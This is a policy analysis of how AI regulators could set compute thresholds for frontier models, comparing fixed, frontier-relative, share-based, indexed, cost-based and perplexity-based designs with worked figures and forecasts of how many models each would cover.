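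The risk from untested abilities, by contrast, depends on how close a model is to the frontier. Nobody has yet seen what the most capable model can do, while many people have had time to study a model that would have been the best a year ago. A model therefore loses most of this risk as it ages. The abilities of larger models may also be harder to predict from smaller ones when improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that such an improvement may look modest in small experiments, so developers may not discover how much it matters until they commit to a large run.

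A threshold based on the largest training runs would still miss some of these surprises. Capability rose sharply from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any change in pretraining, so a regulator relying on pretraining compute would have had no reason to look more closely at o3.

Economic dependence on a model is the closest match to systemic importance in banking. If a third of a country's hospitals used the same model, an outage or a hidden flaw would affect all of them at once, and they would struggle to replace it quickly. The Basel Committee measures the same problem with a bank's share of payments and custody. For an AI model, the natural measure is its share of use. Training compute is a poor substitute because a cheap and efficient model may well have more users than the largest one, so moving the compute threshold up or down does little to address this risk.

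So Waller's argument applies well to dependence and, for another reason, to untested abilities. It does not apply to misuse, where a fixed capability threshold makes the most sense. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which suits untested abilities much better than misuse.

### Whether society can adapt in time

The best argument for a relative threshold, even for misuse, is that a given capability becomes less dangerous as people find ways to defend against it. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities is unrealistic and risks authoritarian controls, and that governments should instead make the most of an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes this buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to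 it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. As more developers become able to build AI systems, controlling which systems exist and who can use them becomes less feasible. Such control also blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore want governments to also reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread. For instance, if software companies fix the flaws that a certain class of model can find, that class becomes less dangerous and a regulator can reasonably raise the threshold above it. In that case, defences improve as frontier models advance and reduce the harm, as Waller's argument requires.

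How well this works depends on the length of the buffer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good measure of it because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their benchmark scores with earlier scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured cybersecurity skills separately and found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index.

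These figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring the gap with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test may be too easy to separate the best models, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The longer gap in cybersecurity is more relevant to misuse than the three-month gap on general benchmarks. The buffer may be longer than either figure if a company demonstrates an ability with a model it has not yet released.

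Even so, about half a year is short for most defences. A software company can write a fix in days or weeks, but Lee's result shows that the delay before users install it gives attackers an opportunity. Hospitals and power companies often run old software for years. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccine stocks or checks on synthetic DNA orders, usually take longer than six months to put in place. Adaptation is therefore a reasonable basis for raising the threshold against some cyberattacks, but a weak one for biological weapons.

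A relative threshold can keep a model designated after open-weight models catch up. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. A model at the top then stays designated for about 17 months, which gives society considerably longer than the buffer alone. But if efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, a developer can match that model after about a year using too little compute to reach the threshold, so the regulator never designates the new model. Distillation could make this possible even sooner.

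The buffer is also of little use unless somebody notices that it has begun. The evaluations and incident reports that come with designation can provide that warning, which is a reason to cover frontier models however older ones are treated. Whether the regulator can then release models of the same capability from designation depends on how far defences against that particular misuse have advanced. Neither the models' training compute nor their distance from the frontier measures that progress.

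## Thresholds set by distance from the largest training run

A frontier-connected threshold rises whenever someone completes a larger training run than any before. The regulator chooses a distance, d, and a reference date:

threshold = largest training run at the reference date ÷ 10^d

The distance, d, is measured in orders of magnitude, so the threshold is a tenth of the largest run when d = 1 and about a third when d = 0.5. In this section, "the frontier" means the models trained with the most compute, regardless of their capabilities.

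| Largest known run (FLOP) | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023: 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4, 2025: 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026: almost 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the New York Times, as cited in a newsletter (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). With d = 1, the threshold in 2023 would have been half the EU's 10^25. It would now be ten times the EU threshold and about equal to the American one.

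### Where the idea comes from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes frontier AI as a category that changes over time. An appendix on legal definitions suggests regulating a model only if it is likely to be more capable than any model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities.

Their reference point rises when someone shows that a capable model is safe, and they do not propose a distance from the largest run. A frontier-connected threshold, by contrast, rises when someone trains a larger model, even if nobody has tested it.

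Linking the boundary to safety evidence is attractive but makes it hard to apply. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a new model may use less compute than a known safe one and still be riskier because of a better algorithm or dataset. The information needed to judge this may also be secret. Kumar and Manning's version in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is easier to apply because it requires only one number.

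The British government also used a relative definition at its 2023 AI Safety Summit. According to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Applying this definition requires a rule for how close a model must be to count as a match, and d specifies that distance in terms of compute.

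### One quarter under the rule

In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator resets the threshold every three months. If d = 1 and the largest run as of 1 January is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold from January to March is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

1. In February, one developer starts a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Another starts a run of 4 × 10^25, which is below it.
2. In March, a third developer completes a run of 2 × 10^27. That model is above the threshold, but the threshold itself stays the same until the end of the quarter.
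3. On 1 April, the regulator raises the threshold to 2 × 10^26. A developer that now repeats the February run of 8 × 10^25 has no extra duties.

The rule has to specify which date counts for each model, because the largest training runs now last longer than a quarter. Epoch AI takes 100 days as their current length, and a quarter has at most 92. The example uses the date training starts, so that developers know the threshold before they commit chips to the run.

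### How many models it covers

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models that would exceed such a threshold in each year from 2025 to 2028. The last column below converts the distance into time, assuming the largest run grows fivefold a year.

| d | Share of the largest run | New models a year (median) | Equivalent frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 6–8 | 9 months |
| 1 | 10% | 14–16 | 17 months |
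| 1.5 | 3.2% | 20–24 | 26 months |

The 90% intervals around these medians are wide, as in the cumulative forecast, because the largest run's share of training compute is so uncertain.

These are yearly figures, whereas the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is cumulative. Comparing 165 with 15 would make the fixed threshold look eleven times as broad. The differences between the cumulative medians give a fairer comparison. (They are only approximate, since a difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.)

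| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | about 15 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | about 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | about 15 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | about 15 |
| **Total** | **142** | **81** | **about 60** |

On this basis, the EU threshold covers about 1.5 times as many new models as the relative one in 2025, and about three times as many in 2028. The American threshold of 10^26 covers fewer new models than the relative one at first, but more from 2026.

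Kumar and Manning's projection of a steady 15 models a year follows from their assumption that the distribution of model sizes relative to the largest training run stays the same, so it is little evidence that the number will be steady.

Epoch AI allows the pattern to change. It counts notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and finds a historical median of three such models a year. Its central projection rises by 11% a year to 11 models in 2030. This implies about seven in 2025 and nine in 2028, both well below Kumar and Manning's figures. Its other scenarios for 2030 range from three models to 56. In the highest scenario, many more companies can afford to train near the frontier, and a relative threshold would cover more new models in 2030 than Kumar and Manning expect above the EU threshold in 2028.

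A regulator could choose d to suit the size of its staff, but the choice also affects which capable models it misses. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, current post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would (0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude). A model with a tenth of the largest run's compute and excellent post-training may therefore match a larger model with little post-training. This favours a d of 1.5 over 0.5, although the threshold would then cover about 15 more models a year.

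### The Basel score applied to AI models

The bank score suggests another kind of relative threshold, based on a model's share of all training compute:

score = 10,000 × model's training compute ÷ total training compute for the year

In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, the total was about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Training compute in 2023 (FLOP) | Share of the total | Score (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
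| Gemini Ultra: 5 × 10^25 | 37% | 3,704 |
| GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25 | 15.6% | 1,556 |
| EU threshold: 10^25 | 7.4% | 741 |
| Basel cut-off: 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.3% | 130 |

The Basel cut-off of 130 basis points would correspond to about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. The largest run used 28 times as much compute, so in 2023 the cut-off would have worked much like a frontier-connected threshold with d = 1.45.

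Relative to the leader, the same cut-off is far lower for AI models than for banks, because training compute is much more concentrated than banking. JPMorgan Chase, the highest-scoring bank, scores between 430 and 529 points, about three to four times the cut-off. An AI threshold equally close to the leader would have been between 1.2 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, slightly above the EU's threshold.

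A share-based score limits how many models can qualify, since no more than 76 can each have 1.3% of a year's compute. The real number would be much lower because the largest runs take most of the compute. A single run also moves a share-based cut-off less than it moves a frontier-connected threshold. If Gemini Ultra had used ten times as much compute, the 130-point cut-off would have risen to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.3 times its actual level, while a frontier-connected threshold would have risen tenfold.

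But the score would be unstable, like the bank version. That larger Gemini run would have cut GPT-4's score from 1,556 points to 359. If the regulator rescored old models every year and total training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, GPT-4 would have fallen to about 380 points in 2024 and 93 in 2025, below the cut-off.

The denominator for a share-based threshold is also much harder to obtain than the single company's figure needed for a frontier-connected threshold, because it requires data from every large AI developer and is not final until the year is over. The Basel Committee collects figures from every bank in its sample, but no authority collects training compute from all large AI developers.

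This score covers a single model, whereas a bank's score covers the whole bank. In 2023 a developer could therefore have trained five models with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, for a combined share of 556 points, without any of them reaching 130. A score for each developer would count all five models together, though it would suit company-wide duties better than tests of a particular model.

### Finding out the size of the largest run

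Even the compute figure for the largest run may be unavailable. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the New York Times gives a figure about twice that for GPT-6 Astra. With d = 1, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold if the first figure is used and below it if the second is used.

The largest run may also have produced a model that its developer has not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes data from Anthropic on three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best released model. The data cover pretraining loss and capability, so they do not show whether any of the three used more compute than GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic has also begun to publish how it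 allocates its compute and plans to bring in outside evaluators, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But Anthropic is free to stop publishing these figures, so a legal threshold can't depend on them.

If the regulator misses a larger run, the threshold is too low and covers too many models. This is safer than setting it too high, but it burdens smaller developers. The leading developer also has a reason not to disclose the run, because its rivals keep their duties until the regulator learns of it.

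The obvious remedy is to require developers to report their training runs, as President Biden's executive order did before it was revoked. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules under the order, covering planned training runs as well as current ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals to make cloud companies report too. These companies already bill customers by chip-hours, from which a regulator can calculate the number of operations.

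Reports are comparable only if everyone counts the same things, and there is no agreed standard. According to the same article, estimates usually cover just the final pretraining run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference may be large, because Epoch AI found that compute for training models to reason had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Under a relative threshold, an inconsistent count for the largest model shifts the threshold for every developer, whereas under a fixed threshold it affects only that model's status.

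Publishing the threshold can reveal the size of the largest training run. If the threshold is set one order of magnitude below that run (d = 1), anyone can multiply it by ten to get the run's size, though not who trained it. The regulator could round the threshold to the nearest half order of magnitude, which would hide the exact size and also spare developers frequent small changes.

A reporting duty needs its own fixed threshold, because a developer cannot be expected to know in advance whether its run is near the largest. Banking rules already combine a fixed €200 billion threshold for publishing figures with a relative score for designation. An AI regulator could likewise require a short report on every run above 10^25 FLOP and reserve heavier duties for models near the frontier.

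The regulator would still have to decide whether to include unreleased models when identifying the largest training run. If it does, a model that the public cannot use may raise the threshold and exempt other models from regulation. One option is to count a run only after its developer has evaluated the model and reported the results. This would prevent unevaluated models from raising the threshold and restore some of the link to safety that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

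### One very large run

A single developer can raise the threshold for everyone by training a much larger model, and may benefit from doing so. A company with several mid-sized models would take on extra duties for the large model, but may not have them for its next mid-sized ones.

Using several top runs as the reference reduces this effect. There are precedents for such a group. Epoch AI, for example, defines frontier language models as those that were among the five largest by compute at publication. Suppose the five largest runs are 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer then completes one of 4 × 10^27. With d = 1, the threshold changes as follows.

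| Reference | Threshold before | Threshold after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 10× |
| Ordinary average of the top five | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.3× |
| Geometric average of the top five | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.1× |
| Median of the top five | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5× |

An ordinary average gives limited protection against a single outlier, because one run can be larger than all the others combined. The geometric average treats each factor of ten equally, which suits quantities that differ this much. The median hardly moves in response to one very large run, and it is the least sensitive to a secret run or a bad estimate. However, a developer with several large models could skew the median by filling most of the top five, so the regulator should count only each developer's largest run.

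Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this problem is real. 机器之心 reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier of capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes post-training. The statement allows for exceptions, and a commenter there suspects that the most capable Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP.

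If GPT-6 Astra used almost 10^27 FLOP, a threshold with d = 1 would be close to 10^26. Most of this year's Claude models would then be below it, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release. A d of 1.5 would lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^25, which would put an unknown number of them above it. Averaging over top runs would also help by lowering the threshold. With either change, distance in compute would still be a poor measure of distance in capability when companies differ in how well they use their compute.

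### Knowing the threshold in advance

Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer should be able to tell before training whether a model will fall under the rules. Kumar and Manning's threshold allows this if it depends on the date training starts. If it depends on the release date instead, the threshold will typically rise by about 55% during a 100-day training run and more than triple during a nine-month run. Epoch AI regards nine months as roughly the longest run that makes economic sense.

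The uncertainty is limited because the largest run to date can be overtaken but cannot shrink, so the threshold never falls unless the regulator corrects an estimate. A developer whose planned run is below the threshold at the start will still be below it at release, as long as the run doesn't grow. A developer above the threshold may prepare for duties that no longer apply when the model is ready, which wastes money but endangers nobody. A bank has less certainty, since its share can rise when other banks shrink.

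The regulator can give more notice by using an older reference, such as the largest run as of a year earlier. The lag allows time to check the figure and delays the effect of a very large run, but it also lowers the threshold. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a one-year lag has the same effect as adding 0.7 to d. With d = 1, the threshold would be a fiftieth of the current largest run instead of a tenth, and if Kumar and Manning's pattern holds, it would cover roughly 25 models a year instead of 15.

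To keep the class at its original size, the regulator could combine the lag with a d of 0.3. The threshold would then be half of last year's largest run, or a tenth of this year's. This works only while the largest run grows fivefold a year. If it stopped growing, the threshold would rise to half of the largest run within a year, and only four or five new models a year would qualify. If growth doubled to tenfold a year, the threshold would fall to a twentieth of the largest run and cover more models. A lag therefore helps developers predict the threshold but makes it harder for the regulator to predict how many models will qualify.

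### Models that leave the class

If the threshold applies to existing models as well as new ones, a model loses its designation once larger runs raise the threshold above its training compute. With fivefold annual growth and d = 1, this takes about 17 months for a model that starts as the largest and about five months for one that starts with twice the threshold's compute.

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable. Models would remain in the class for eight or nine months on average, so with 15 new ones a year, about 11 would be in it at any time. But a model doesn't change when it leaves the class, and it may have more users than when it was new. Its provider would no longer have to report serious incidents or protect the model from theft. Losing the incident reports would be a particular problem for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, because the regulator would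 have few other ways to learn of misuse.

The regulator can avoid this by applying the threshold only once, when training starts, and keeping the model in the class afterwards. The class would then grow at a steady rate of about 15 models a year, or 60 over four years, compared with 142 under the EU threshold. A compromise would end the most expensive duties, such as repeated evaluations, when a model falls below the threshold, but keep the security and incident-reporting duties for as long as people use the model.

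None of this helps with new models that were never in the class. Although the count stays steady at 15, the amount of compute a model can use and still fall below the threshold keeps rising. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, a model just below the threshold in 2028 will have about 69 times the compute of one just below it in 2025. About 80 of the 142 new models above 10^25 FLOP would be outside the relative class. This is a serious defect for misuse, where the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on its rank. Better training methods make the defect worse.

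### Combining relative and fixed tests

One safeguard is a fixed level above which the duties always apply, however large other models become:

threshold = the smaller of (largest run ÷ 10^d) and the fixed level

With d = 1 and a fixed level of 10^26 FLOP, the relative part determines the threshold until the largest training run passes 10^27 FLOP. After that, the threshold stays at 10^26. GPT-6 Astra's training run is almost at 10^27, so a law with these numbers would soon have an ordinary fixed threshold, which would cover 34 new models in 2028 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Raising the fixed level to 10^27 would postpone the change by about 17 months. The safeguard works, but only by replacing the relative threshold with a fixed one, which the regulator must then revise as methods improve.

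Anderljung and colleagues suggest a fixed level for the opposite purpose, to exempt small developers. They propose that models below about 10^26 FLOP could initially be exempt, to remove any doubt for academics and small companies. Combined with a relative threshold, the rule would be:

threshold = the larger of (largest run ÷ 10^d) and the exempt level

This exemption was reasonable in 2023, when no known model had used that much compute and a run of that size would have cost around $100 million or more. According to McCandlish, it would now cover most of the Claude models released this year. A fixed exemption level can therefore exclude some of the most capable models.

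American laws have mostly combined compute with money. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test too, but legislators removed it in March 2026 and adopted California's newer wording. Requiring a model to meet two tests covers fewer models and protects small companies, but a developer's revenue or spending is a poor indicator of what a cheap and efficient model can do.

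The American rule for G-SIBs instead applies the stricter of two results. A simple AI version would designate any model that met either a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP or a relative threshold with d = 1. The relative threshold would currently add no models, because every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute is already above 10^25 FLOP. It would add models only if the largest run were smaller than 10^26 FLOP, as it was in 2023.

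The combination is more useful if the two tests trigger different duties, as the two bank scores carry different surcharges. Meeting the fixed test could trigger requirements for security measures, incident reports and tests for misuse. Meeting the relative test could add more extensive evaluation before release, to look for abilities that no earlier model has had. By Kumar and Manning's medians, 48 new models in 2028 would be subject to the basic duties, and about 15 of them would be subject to the full set.

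This resembles the tiered proposals that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes. For instance, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in 2024, would require developers of lower-compute models to register them and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to have a safety plan and a permit. Those tiers are set at different amounts of compute, whereas a relative upper tier would keep the most demanding work focused on a similar number of models each year.

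The upper tier would still miss some models that belong in it. A Claude model that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP would be subject only to the basic duties, although its abilities were as new as those of a much larger model. Officials in a two-tier system would therefore need the power to move individual models up, like the Commission's power to designate models below the EU threshold. They could use the results of the basic tests to decide when to do this.

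## Thresholds that change by a formula

With an indexed threshold, legislators decide once how the number will move, and a published calculation then moves it on fixed dates. The general form is:

new threshold = base threshold × index now ÷ index at the base date

If the index measures algorithmic efficiency, the regulator divides the threshold by the index's growth instead of multiplying. A frontier-connected threshold also follows a formula, but it depends on one company's largest training run. An index can use a trend across many runs, or a price, so a single developer has less influence on it.

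### The parts of an index

The base date is the date at which the original number counts as correct. For the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, it could be December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the law, or August 2025, when the duties began to apply. If the index grew 4.5-fold a year, the threshold in December 2026 would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the first date and about 7 × 10^25 with the second. The first figure is almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's training run. The choice matters much less for banks, where moving the GDP base from 2019 back to 2012–13 raises the correction only from 1.4 to 1.8.

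The interval between adjustments also matters more for AI than for banks. The Fed would adjust its bank coefficients once a year, which is often enough when GDP grows by about 5%. A yearly AI adjustment would multiply the threshold by 4.5 at once, and a developer could avoid the extra duties by postponing a training run for a few weeks. Quarterly adjustments would raise the threshold by 46% each time, and monthly ones by 13%.

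The new number also has to be published in time. Under the Federal Reserve's proposal, a bank would score its figures for the end of 2027 with coefficients published in the last quarter of 2028. Banks can tolerate this delay because average GDP is fairly predictable. An AI developer needs to know the threshold before training starts, so the formula would have to use older data. It would also need rules for which estimate to use and what to do if there is none. The Fed's proposal generally takes the latest GDP estimate available on 30 September and lets the Fed substitute a comparable figure if there is no estimate.

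Smoothing limits the effect of an unusual year. The Fed would average GDP over three years, each of which counts for about a third of the total. But when compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the latest year makes up 79% of a three-year total, so an ordinary average does little smoothing. If growth jumps to 20-fold for one year, the ordinary average rises 17-fold, while the geometric average rises 7.4-fold.

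A cap limits how much the threshold can change at each adjustment. With a cap of threefold a year, the threshold would only triple after that jump, and the law would have to specify whether the remainder carries over to later adjustments. Without a carryover, the threshold would stay behind the index permanently instead of eventually making up the difference.

A falling threshold needs a floor. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold that falls at the same rate drops from 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 in just over four years. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its marker for general-purpose models, so nearly all of them would then count as systemic-risk models.

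Finally, the formula needs a rule for years when the index reverses. The Fed would leave its coefficients unchanged if average GDP fell, to avoid raising capital requirements in a recession. An AI index could reverse because developers trained smaller flagship models or because chips became more expensive. A threshold that could rise but never fall would exempt more models after each reversal, and the Fed's reason for such a rule would not apply. A regulator worried mainly about missing a dangerous model would prefer to cut the threshold immediately and delay increases.

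### Two years from 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a regulator starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and adjusts it by one index for two years. Suppose also that the compute of the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the four- to fivefold range that Epoch AI recommended in 2024. Efficiency triples every year, slightly faster than Ho and colleagues estimated, chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, and consumer prices rise by 3% a year.

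| Index | Yearly change | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest runs | × 4.5 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Distance from the largest run |
| Money cost of training, adjusted for inflation | × 1.53 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Real cost of a run at the threshold |
| Hardware price-performance | × 1.49 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Dollar cost of a run at the threshold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ÷ 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Capability of a model at the threshold |

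The highest threshold is about 180 times the lowest. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be at a quarter of the highest threshold and 45 times the lowest. Each threshold follows correctly from a different aim, so better data would not settle which one is right. Choosing the index therefore means choosing the aim, which the AI Act leaves partly open.

A formula that combined the indices would keep neither capability nor distance from the largest training run constant. Multiplying the threshold by 4.5 and dividing it by three each year would bring it to about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the cost-based results.

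The gap of 180 depends on the assumed rates. With Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 for efficiency, the lowest threshold would be 2.3 × 10^24 and the gap would be about 90.

After choosing an aim, the regulator still has to define exactly what the index measures. Epoch AI's data up to May 2024 give several growth rates for training compute.

| Models in the index | Growth per year | 10^25 FLOP after two years |
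|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release, since 2018, with two Go-playing systems | 3.3× | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Ten largest at release, since 2018, without them | 4.2× | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Ten largest at release, 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 9.0 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI leaves out the Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because they used most of their compute to simulate games, which is not typical of modern AI. Excluding them is reasonable for research, but in a law it would change the threshold by more than half, and developers would have good reason to dispute it.

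Estimating the growth rate from a shorter period reflects current conditions better but makes the estimate much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Over two years, growth at the rates in that interval would raise a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

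IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish supports the change because the higher threshold may miss capable models. He expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

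An efficiency index would also have produced roughly a tenfold cut. Between the American executive order of October 2023 and June 2026, it would have reduced the order's 10^26 threshold about sevenfold if efficiency grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, and about 17-fold if it grew by a factor of three. An index based on the largest training runs would have raised the threshold about 50-fold.

### Thresholds in money

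California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million cost threshold every year for consumer price inflation, starting in 2026. Developers would have calculated the cost of compute using average cloud prices at the start of training.

The inflation adjustment would have mattered much less than the falling price of compute. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations when the law takes effect. Two years later, at the rates in the example above, the cost threshold has risen to $106 million, which buys 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Without the inflation adjustment, it would buy 2.2 × 10^26. A new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $90 million and fall outside the law, although two years earlier it would have cost $200 million and been covered.

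A cost test thus works like a threshold indexed to price-performance, except that nobody has to calculate the index or amend the law. It still spares developers with small budgets, as intended. But the same budget buys more compute every year, and better methods get more capability from that compute. If efficiency also tripled each year, a model at the cost threshold after two years would be as capable as one trained with about 21 times the original compute and the original methods.

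Market prices can also change which models a cost threshold covers, for reasons unrelated to risk. If a chip shortage raised cloud prices by half, a training run that used to cost $80 million would cost $120 million and meet the threshold. SB 1047 at least used average prices, so a company with cheap chips of its own couldn't claim a lower cost than its competitors.

Among the laws now in force, California's SB 53 does not index its threshold of 10^26 operations or its $500 million revenue test, and New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's wording. Inflation of 3% a year would reduce the real value of $500 million by about 14% in five years, which hardly matters for companies whose spending on compute grows several-fold a year. The lack of any adjustment to the compute threshold has much larger effects.

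### Perplexity as a yardstick

A regulator that wants to hold capability constant could measure capability directly instead of estimating efficiency gains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on perplexity in November 2026. Perplexity is, in effect, the average number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next token, so a lower figure means better prediction. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.70 to about 2.0.

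Pachocki argues that advances in AI come mainly from better prediction of a very large body of data. Loss, which measures prediction error, is attractive as a basis for a threshold because it responds to better methods as well as to more compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the model still meets the threshold, and nobody has to estimate the efficiency gain. One METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI than compute for this reason.

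OpenAI's proposal would limit development, which is stricter than designation. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

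These limits would change with safety evidence, while an ordinary index changes whether or not anyone has learned to control the models. How soon each limit began to bind would depend on the pace of progress. A limit set 0.05 below the current best loss would begin to bind in about two years and three months at OpenAI's pace before February 2026, but in about four months at its pace since.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but made three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

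| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

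Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be very capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had changed how it splits text into tokens, or had trained for a goal other than predicting the next token, because a company can have legitimate reasons for doing either. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors inspect training methods and data, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

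The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks in which a model practises) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

The first objection applies equally to a designation threshold, which would also miss o3. The other two are weaker against designation, because a designated developer may still train and release the model and so has less to gain from distorting a measurement or changing its training. Larsen and colleagues worry most that unused algorithmic advances would build up under a limit and then leak or allow a sudden catch-up. That concern hardly applies to designation.

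Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much a perplexity threshold would drift. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result held whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. If it also applies to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a fixed perplexity threshold would still need regular correction.

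Comparing models from different companies is an easier problem to solve. Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble the text fairly easily.

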